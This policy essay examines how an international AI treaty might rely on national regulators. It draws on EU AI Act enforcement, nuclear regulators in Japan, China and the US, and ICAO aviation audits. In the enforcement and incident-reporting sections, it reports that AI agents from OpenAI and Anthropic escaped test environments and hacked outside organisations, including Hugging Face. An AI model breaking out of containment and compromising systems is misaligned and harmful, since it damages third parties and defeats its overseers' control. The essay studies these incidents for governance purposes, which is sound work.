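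The February draft, which had not yet reached parliament, would also let a company request a binding opinion on how the Act applies to its product. Businesses would welcome the certainty, but a small staff might have to rely heavily on the company's own description of the product. An unpaid advisory council of academics, business groups, unions and civil society could offer expertise, though its opinions would not be binding.

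Poland's AI regulator lost control of its staff because the government wanted to save money, not because it set out to capture the regulator. This would be hard to challenge under a treaty that only required independence, because Poland's draft still contains the required promise of independence.

### Why the Commission supervises the most powerful models

The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, supervises the models that matter most for a treaty. It, rather than national authorities, has exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act's preamble justifies this by the need to concentrate expertise. Poland's digital ministry made the same argument about a single country, and the shortage of specialists would be worse if 27 countries each needed a team able to test the most advanced models.

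The EU had also seen regulators apply one law very differently. Under its data protection rules, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. For many American technology firms, that country is Ireland. In December 2020, the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Regulators in other countries objected, and in 2021 their joint board made the Irish regulator reassess the fine, which rose to €225 million.

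National regulators might also have favoured domestic companies. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, France, where the model developer Mistral is based, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for models like Mistral's. A French regulator under the same political pressure might have found it hard to be strict with the company.

Even the EU, whose members trust each other far more than the United States and China do, did not rely on national regulators for the most powerful systems. This counts against the independent-regulator design, but European governments gave up little control over their own industry because most of the companies concerned are American. Washington and Beijing would give up a great deal of control, and they are unlikely to create a central authority that can fine their companies, which the EU's arrangement depends on.

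If a company builds a high-risk product on another company's model, a national authority supervises the product and the AI Office supervises the model. The think tank interface found no clear guidance on how the two regulators should run a joint investigation.

Centralisation also did not make the supervisor independent of politics. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compare enforcement by the Commission, by an arm's-length agency, and by a combination of the two, and they prefer the combination. The AI Office is instead entirely inside the Commission, a political executive. EU commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, but they propose laws, promote European industry and negotiate trade with the United States. The Commission can also decide which models pose a "systemic risk" and so face the strictest rules. It can adjust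 the thresholds unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

American pressure makes this a practical concern. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". An official deciding whether to penalise OpenAI works for the same institution that would have to deal with any American retaliation.

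### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It first used these powers later that month, issuing formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

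One set of requests concerned model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

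When the Commission requests information, it still relies on the company's answer, although it can fine the company for a false one. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. This power is the closest the Act comes to a verification-first design, because the regulator would observe the model's behaviour directly. However, foreign governments have no right to take part in the evaluation or repeat it.

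In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Virkkunen had convened the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October to discuss such incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By 4 December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

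It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under this interpretation, the regulator's authority would begin only after containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader interpretation, under which the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could challenge either interpretation in court.

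This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a treaty. A developer might use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all, and a government's secret project would have no reason to enter the European market.

### What incident reports told the Commission

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", under the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

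The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, was an early test of the system. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office and the public. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before these became public, and would provide more information (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

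The Commission therefore learned who was responsible from the company itself, before it had any power to impose fines. That is a success for incident reporting. But the first report left important questions open. In October the Commission was still asking for details and asking whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

The Commission also did not discover the breach. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Because Hugging Face was already investigating, staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. A company whose model escaped but was caught before it harmed anyone outside would face much less pressure to report. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents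 may not be.

Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap. The AI Office runs a secure inbox where engineers and contractors can report a developer and answer questions anonymously (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its developer. However, the general complaints form doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models, and it requires a name.

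Incident reporting does not seem to require any particular political system. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made it compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A treaty could probably require it without settling how independent each country's regulator should be. Reporting would help most with accidents that companies were willing to admit, and least with breaches that governments had ordered.

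### How far regulators differ under one court

EU states apply the same law but have organised their market surveillance in very different ways. By early 2026, 17 of the 19 states that had chosen or proposed a structure had divided the work among existing regulators. The table shows some of the arrangements that interface describes, with details of the German draft law from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

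| State | Market surveillance authorities | Arrangement, chosen or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 1 | Existing communications regulator |
| Poland | 1 | New commission with staff in the digital ministry |
| Germany | 2 | Mainly the network regulator, with the financial supervisor for its sector |
| Spain | 7 | Existing regulators alongside an AI agency attached to a ministry |
| Ireland | 13 | Existing regulators, with a new AI office to coordinate them |
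| France | 14 | Existing regulators |

The number of authorities in a country does not show how well it supervises AI. A bank supervisor that has examined lending software for years may do better than a new AI agency, and Ireland's coordinating office could give 13 regulators access to the same experts. But the variation between countries makes it hard for an outsider to judge what a finding means. A clean report from Lithuania comes from one agency, but in France each of 14 bodies might assume that another had looked at the problem.

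The Court of Justice can narrow differences in regulators' independence, as it has in data protection. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, partly because the data protection authority's office was integrated into the Federal Chancellery, which supplied its staff. Poland's AI commission would have a similar weakness. But the 2012 ruling applied a rule requiring "complete independence". The AI Act's wording is looser, so the court might well accept Poland's arrangement.

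Even a clear rule may be enforced too late to protect a regulator. Hungary reorganised its data protection authority and ended the commissioner's term early, at the start of 2012. The EU Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in April 2014, when his successor had been in office for more than two years. AI developers could train several generations of models in that time. A treaty between the United States and China would almost certainly have no court with comparable powers.

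## Nuclear safety: regulators in Japan, China and the United States

Japan, China and the United States belong to a treaty that requires them to keep their nuclear regulators separate from the organisations that promote nuclear power. No court enforces the treaty, and no inspectors check compliance. An AI treaty that relied on national regulators in Washington and Beijing would probably work similarly, so the nuclear treaty's record is a useful guide.

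### A duty to separate regulators from promoters

Governments negotiated the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It applies only to civil nuclear power stations on land. Article 8 requires each party to set up a regulator with enough authority, competence, money and staff to license and inspect these stations. Each party must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

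Article 8 sets a narrower requirement than independence from government. It lets a regulator take orders from a minister, as long as that minister isn't also responsible for getting reactors built.

The parties check on one another by reading reports. Roughly every three years, each country describes how it has met its obligations, answers written questions from the others, and defends its report at a meeting in Vienna. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) advises that the regulator should write the national report and involve plant operators, so the main evidence of a regulator's independence comes from the regulator itself.

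The convention has no verification provisions, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, points out. If two countries disagree about how to apply it, they must consult each other at a meeting, but the convention provides no further step. Member countries' debates about the national reports are confidential. This probably makes engineers more candid with one another, but the public cannot find out which regulators were criticised.

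The reviews involve substantial scrutiny. At the latest one, in April 2026, the 98 parties put 5,481 written questions to each other and left only 79 unanswered, according to the *Summary Report* of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026). Thirteen parties sent no report and 33 asked no questions, but most of these countries have no nuclear power stations, so the gaps matter less than they might seem to. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, submitted its report late. An account titled *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026) says the report was well received, but outsiders cannot check this because the proceedings are confidential.

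In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that his agency review the safety of one in ten of the world's nuclear plants, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments objected, and the plan they adopted that September only encouraged countries to invite reviewers. In 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also rejected a Swiss amendment that would have required safety improvements at existing plants, and issued a non-binding declaration instead.

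### Japan: a regulator inside the promoting ministry

Japan joined the convention in 1995. From 2001, its main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked NISA's work, but it had little direct power over the electricity companies.

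In 2007, before this arrangement failed, the IAEA sent a team to review it at the Japanese government's invitation. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of METI's energy agency, and suggested that the law could make this clearer.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a former president of the Science Council of Japan. In its July 2012 report, the inquiry called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

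The inquiry described how the industry had captured its regulators. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all mains and backup power. It decided they need not, and asked the electricity companies to write the justification. By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cause such a loss there, but NISA did not force TEPCO to act. NISA had also learned of emergency measures that American regulators ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but never passed them on to the companies. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

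NISA could be captured without anyone bribing it or ordering it to ignore problems. Officials had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, and a stricter rule would have implied that those assurances were wrong. The companies also feared that a stricter rule would help people who were suing them. NISA's staff knew less about reactors than the companies did, which made capture easier, because a regulator in this position has to rely on the industry for its facts and may over time come to rely on it for its opinions too.

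It also made concealment easier. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the ground around the reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. It did not give NISA this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Whistleblowers had little reason to come forward. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the ministry that the company was hiding damage. Officials gave TEPCO his name, and the public did not hear about the falsified records until 2002.

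Under a verification-first treaty, foreign inspectors could have seen that the emergency generators stood in basements near the sea. But the most important evidence was a calculation in TEPCO's files, and inspectors would have needed the right to demand it or the skill to repeat it. The 2007 IAEA team reviewed laws, organisation and procedures. A similar review of an AI regulator could find the regulator well run without discovering that its staff copied their risk assessments from the developers.

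Japan had a free press, competitive elections and independent courts, but its public learned how weak its nuclear regulation was only after three meltdowns. This also weakens the argument that openness at home makes foreign checks unnecessary. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, predicts that democracies' compliance with an AI treaty would be "genuine and observable", while authoritarian states would comply only when they chose to.

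### What Japan's reform changed

In September 2012 Japan replaced both its nuclear regulators with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms, with parliament's consent. Staff who come from a ministry that promotes nuclear power are generally not supposed to return to it. In 2014 the NRA absorbed a separate organisation of several hundred technical specialists, which made it less dependent on the industry's expertise.

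The new authority has caught a company altering evidence. Japan Atomic Power wanted to restart the second reactor at its Tsuruga plant, and had to show that no active fault ran beneath it. In 2020 the NRA's examiners noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples from the site. The NRA refused the restart in November 2024 because it could not rule out an active fault. This was its first refusal since stricter rules came into force in 2013. It required both skilled examiners and a regulator willing to refuse a company that had spent years and a great deal of money trying to reopen the reactor.

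The government has since regained some control from the NRA. In 2023 it moved the limits on how long reactors may run from a law that the NRA administers to one that METI administers, so that some reactors can operate for more than 60 years. The NRA approved the accompanying safety rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. His vote and reasons are public, whereas the old system might have produced no public dissent.

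### Is China's regulator competent without being independent?

China founded its National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) in 1984. It is now part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and its director, Dong Baotong, is also a vice minister there. Other bodies promote nuclear power. The National Energy Administration plans new capacity, and large state-owned companies build and run the plants. Formally, China separates regulation from promotion more clearly than Japan did before Fukushima, and it probably satisfies Article 8.

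However, the NNSA is not independent of the national leadership. The Communist Party controls who leads the NNSA and the nuclear companies. The head of the largest company, China National Nuclear Corporation, has traditionally held a rank equal to a vice minister's, so the NNSA's director may have to give orders to someone of the same rank. In early 2011 the research office of the State Council, China's cabinet, recommended giving the NNSA more authority by moving it out of the ministry and placing it directly under the State Council, but the government left it where it was.

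The NNSA's lack of staff was easier to fix. An IAEA team reviewed the NNSA in 2010, again by invitation. It found the system sound but said the regulator would need more people and money to keep up with the building programme. By 2016, when a second team visited, the NNSA had grown from a few hundred people to roughly a thousand, including its regional offices and technical support centre. That team found that China had acted on most of the earlier advice.

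There is decent evidence that China's NNSA does its job well. A few days after the Fukushima accident, the State Council stopped approving new plants and ordered safety checks on every reactor in operation or under construction. It did not resume approvals until October 2012. China now runs more than 50 reactors and reports that none has had an event at or above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. Chinese authorities assign these ratings themselves, so they could understate a minor event. A serious release of radiation would be much harder to hide, because instruments in neighbouring countries would detect it.

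A 2021 incident at Taishan, a plant in Guangdong province partly owned by the French utility EDF, shows the limits of this evidence more clearly. Some fuel rods in one reactor had begun leaking radioactive gas into the cooling water. In June, CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that supplied the reactor, had asked the US government for permission to share American technical help. Framatome had warned that the Chinese regulator was raising the permitted radiation levels outside the plant to avoid shutting it down.

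The NNSA denied this. It said it had only approved a limit on gas in the cooling water, and estimated that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 rods were damaged. EDF said that under its own rules in France it would have shut the reactor down. The Chinese operator shut it down at the end of July.

The NNSA's decision may well have been reasonable. Reactors often run safely with a few damaged rods, and there is no sign that the leak harmed anyone. But foreigners heard about the leak because a French supplier needed an American export permit, and they could not check the NNSA's figures. If a regulator has to show technical competence through results that outsiders can check, the NNSA did not show it at Taishan, though it was probably competent.

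"Competence without independence" therefore only partly describes the NNSA. It has some independence from the promoters of nuclear power, which NISA lacked, but almost none from the Party. This combination has worked for reactor safety because the leadership has little to gain from an unsafe reactor, and an accident would endanger its citizens and its whole nuclear programme. A secret training run, however, could give the leadership a military advantage, and we cannot infer from the NNSA's record what a Chinese regulator would do if its superiors had ordered the breach.

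### International inspection in China is voluntary

The essay that offers China's nuclear sector as a model for AI correctly mentions that the IAEA inspects it, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require China to accept these inspections. The treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. China and the United States are among the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

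China's safeguards agreement, which came into force in 1989, is a voluntary offer. Under its first article, China accepts safeguards on nuclear material at peaceful facilities in its territory that it designates. The IAEA chooses which of these facilities to inspect, and it has picked only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant and a small research reactor. The agreement also allows China to withdraw material from safeguards. Under its additional protocol, in force since 2002, China mainly gives the IAEA information about its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

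The IAEA has little reason to inspect more in China. China may lawfully make nuclear weapons elsewhere, so checking that one civil plant has not supplied them would reveal little about its arsenal. The weapon states made voluntary offers to accept inspections partly to answer complaints that only other countries' industries had to do so. The United States' offer excludes any site of direct national security significance.

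Safeguards inspectors also do not judge how well the NNSA regulates safety. Three quite different international checks apply to China's civil nuclear industry:

| Check | Subject | How it applies in China |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety | China's own report on its power stations | China must report and respond to questions |
| IAEA regulatory review mission | The NNSA's legal powers, staff and procedures | China decides whether to invite it |
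| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material at selected civil sites | China lists the sites, and the IAEA chooses among them |

None of China's nuclear inspection arrangements lets a foreign inspector enter a site against Beijing's wishes. An AI treaty on the same terms would let each country choose which data centres to open to inspection, and a government planning to cheat would leave out the one it meant to use. China's safeguards agreement is still a useful precedent for routine cooperation, because Chinese operators have had foreign inspectors in some sensitive plants for decades. But it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a challenge inspection.

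### The American commission under presidential direction

The United States dealt early with the conflict between promotion and regulation. Its Atomic Energy Commission had both roles until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five members with staggered five-year terms, at most three from one party. By law the president could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

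In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), under which the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also requires the commission to cut staff in consultation with DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, and to rewrite all of its regulations by November 2026 with DOGE and the White House budget office. If the defence or energy department has already tested a reactor design, the order limits the NRC's review to new risks from civilian use.

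The order's complaint is serious. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Faster reviews could be safe and useful. But the order also sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and requires the NRC to be guided by that goal when it rewrites its rules. This will make it harder for the NRC to refuse an application.

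The order also accuses the NRC of dragging out its reviews because it charges applicants by the hour. People usually worry that a regulator funded by fees will be too lenient. Both problems can occur, since hourly fees reward delay and fees per licence reward approval. ControlAI's proposed AI regulator, which might be funded by company fees, would have to avoid both incentives.

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chair, without giving a cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law and long-standing precedent.

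A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned most of that precedent. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission. By six votes to three, the court struck down the law that protected her from dismissal without cause and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who answers to voters for how officials use it, so the president must be able to dismiss any official who exercises that power.

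The case concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions can now probably be dismissed at will. The test is whether an agency exercises executive power, for instance by issuing binding rules for companies, judging cases against them or suing them. The NRC makes rules, grants licences and fines operators, so it would find it very hard to claim an exception. On the same day, the court upheld protection from at-will dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history, but a new AI regulator would have no such history to rely on.

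A treaty could not easily restore the protection either, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that the Constitution prevails over international agreements. If an AI treaty required every party to protect its regulator from dismissal by the head of government, the United States probably could not comply, even if the president and Congress wanted to.

Other countries could follow these events in the news, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety gave them few ways to respond. It isn't clear that the order breaches Article 8, which separates the regulator from *other* bodies that promote nuclear power but does not plainly forbid giving the regulator itself a promotional duty. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished writing its report for the 2026 review, the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), two months after Hanson's dismissal. The report includes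 a section by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. When the Contracting Parties listed the main issues that countries had in common, they mentioned regulatory independence only as a reason for stable funding.

### What Congress could still do

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's control of the commission by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a supermajority to approve it. If three members came from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would mean that at least one minority member had to agree. The Senate could also refuse to confirm new members until it trusted the president's choices.

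How well this would protect the public depends on what happens when the regulator cannot act. Suppose a president dismisses both minority members of an AI commission and leaves their seats empty, so that it can no longer reach four votes. If developers need a licence before they train a large model, as ControlAI proposes, nobody can lawfully start a new run, and the president has a strong reason to fill the seats. If developers may go ahead unless the commission objects, a president who wants no restrictions has a reason to leave the seats empty. Requiring licences is safer, but it would let a Senate majority or a stubborn president stop a whole industry, and Congress would be under great pressure to relax the rule.

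Voting rules also cannot make up for a loss of staff. A commission that needs four votes for every decision may still unanimously approve a dangerous model if the staff who would have spotted the danger have left.

### What proposals for a US AI regulator provide

The United States has no AI regulator of this kind. Koonin reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with government evaluators, and that the order cannot be read as permitting compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hold back American leadership in AI.

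Even so, the government has blocked models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in the same month the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. The scheme had no published standard for companies to meet, and nothing to stop officials from favouring one developer over another.

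Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly system on 14 July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to the SEC. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. The tests would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template.

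The Council on Foreign Relations worries mainly about independence from the companies. Under FINRA's rules, public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The Council's experts would therefore keep industry money from influencing the safety standards and have outside institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, do the testing. They would also bind companies to provide funding and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

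These safeguards would do little to protect the body from a president. Its directors might be private citizens whom he could not dismiss, but its legal force would come from the government agency overseeing it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated an AI body the same way, a government agency would make the final decision on excluding a developer from the market, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that agency's leaders.

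ARI comes closer to addressing political interference. It wants government to set compulsory standards, with penalties that do not depend on "political whims" and a defined procedure for pausing a dangerous model. Private auditors could eventually check compliance, but the government would have to do so first because there is no market for such auditors yet. ARI's minimum conditions do not include fixed terms or protection from dismissal. They rely on clear rules, which is probably more realistic given the Supreme Court's ruling.

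Clear rules work best when somebody can go to court over them. But rules enforced in American courts would protect companies from a hostile president better than they would protect other countries from a lenient one. A developer that loses a licence can sue, and a judge can check whether the regulator followed its own standard. Challenging a regulator that wrongly approves a model or ignores a violation is much harder, because American courts are reluctant to review a decision not to enforce the law. A foreign government would have even less chance of bringing such a case.

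The Council on Foreign Relations would also reserve seats for allied governments, because officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not trust an American body funded by American companies. Depending on what they could see, the allied representatives might get direct evidence of how American models perform in tests, but China would not have a seat.

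## Auditing national regulators: aviation, anti-doping and an AI proposal

If an international body could test how well a national regulator worked, other countries would not have to trust the regulator's independence. National agencies would still license and inspect AI developers. Foreign auditors would examine the agencies, and other countries would penalise a state that failed the audit. This combines elements of the independent-regulator and verification-first designs, and aviation has used a version of it since 1999.

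### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms or AI projects. A state could fail certification if its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review this plan alongside several others. They report that the plan would require a licence for training above a suggested compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. Cloud providers could then turn away developers without a licence.

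States that fail certification would lose trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Certification might require both bans, so every new member would add to the pressure on states outside the scheme. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the scheme could start with a few major players.

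The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify a phone with a foreign chatbot on it, but not a car whose maker used an uncertified country's model to design the brakes. Chips are easier to withhold. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes denying advanced chips to any state without a certified system for regulating advanced AI, and notes that one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain. The threat would be powerful against most countries but weak against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and against China once it can make enough of its own.

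Members would also lose far more by decertifying a large country than a small one. If the IAIO decertified the United States, every other member would have to give up American software and cloud services. Its auditors would know this, and their governments would be tempted to find a reason to pass the United States with conditions.

Like the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, the scheme leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to need a different approach.

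### A treaty that relies on AI safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues include military AI in their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risks unacceptable, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

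A government might let only its own institute inspect a model developed at home, so the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. The United States would then rely on a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model. The treaty provides some other evidence, including records of chip sales, remote monitoring of data centres, and inspections that an international body might carry out. But it does not include an audit of the institutes themselves, which is the main thing the IAIO would add.

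The paper is also unclear about how much power the institutes would have. Its abstract gives their network the authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to each state. The American institute, CAISI, cannot currently block a release, so the United States would need a new law or another agency to act on its findings.

The science of testing models is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Rewording a prompt can change a model's results considerably, so two honest institutes could disagree about the same model, and a dishonest one could choose prompts that gave the result its government wanted. A foreign auditor would find it difficult to distinguish honest disagreement from manipulation.

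### How ICAO audits an aviation authority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, audits national authorities rather than airlines. ICAO reports that by January 2025 its audits had covered 187 member states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

Before an audit, the state submits information through an online system, and ICAO uses it to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. The auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system. Most of these would translate easily to AI:

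| Critical element | In aviation | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A law giving the authority its powers | A law allowing a regulator to stop a training run |
| 2. Specific regulations | Rules for pilots, aircraft and airlines | Compute thresholds and testing rules |
| 3. State system | An authority with a clear role and enough money | The same |
| 4. Technical staff | Qualified inspectors | People who can test models and interpret power records |
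| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, checklists and safety information | Inspection procedures and testing software |
| 6. Licensing | Proper checks before the authority issues a licence | Proper checks before a training licence |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence holders | Continuing inspection of developers and data centres |
| 8. Resolving problems | Proof that companies have corrected faults | The same |

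ICAO calls the first five "establishment" elements because they concern what a state has set up, and the last three "implementation" elements because they concern what it does. Most EU states would have failed an AI audit at the third element in mid-2025 because they had not yet named their authorities.

The auditors mark each question satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

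This formula can give too high a score to a state that has good laws but does little with them. Suppose 400 of those 600 questions concerned establishment, and the state satisfied all of these but none of the others. It would score 67 per cent without properly supervising a single airline. The separate scores for each element would reveal the problem, so an AI treaty should base its penalties on those scores rather than the total.

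Outside ratings of AI governance are even more likely to reward paperwork. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to assess countries' capacity for cross-border enforcement. One indicator is whether a country's accreditation body has signed a mutual recognition arrangement, which is easy to check but does not show whether anyone has inspected a data centre.

After an ICAO audit, the state draws up a plan to correct the problems the auditors found. ICAO can confirm some corrections from documents, mostly changes to laws and organisation, but it sends a team back to check much of the practical work. Between audits, ICAO can demand information, and a state that fails to answer properly may receive a new finding for that alone.

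If a state lets an airline or airport operate below minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. It names the state publicly and gives the technical details to all its members. Each member decides how to respond; ICAO does not ground aircraft itself. The named state must report regularly on its progress.

### What the scores show

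ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69 per cent in 2025. Its previous safety plan had set a target of 85 per cent for every state by 2026. States were weakest at resolving known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. Two of these three are implementation elements, so many states are probably better at writing rules than applying them.

Individual states' scores vary widely around the average. South Korea scored almost 99 per cent in 2008, while Thailand scored roughly a third in 2015. Scores can also rise quickly, as India's did from about 70 per cent in 2018 to about 86 per cent in 2022. Anyone can compare states' latest scores online using ICAO's *USOAP Results*, but some of those scores are old. Poland's aviation authority, ULC, lists full or partial audits in 2008 and 2018, with the next planned for 2028.

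ICAO has limited capacity to audit states faster. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate, visiting 187 states once would take more than nine years. ICAO identified 2,862 problems in 2025 and closed 985. Its new deputy director for monitoring thinks ICAO should consider a time limit on old results, but ICAO has not decided on one. AI audits would have to be much more frequent, because a regulator that could handle the models of two years ago might be unable to handle today's.

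ICAO also recently trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish a process that exists formally from one that people actually use. This distinction would be just as important in AI, where a developer can produce a long risk assessment that had no effect on what it built.

### How market access adds pressure

A poor score matters more when companies lose business because of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts an authority in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Assessors look for proof that an authority does its work as well as having rules. For example, FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor’s Checklist* (2025)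 tells them to ask for evidence of completed licensing.

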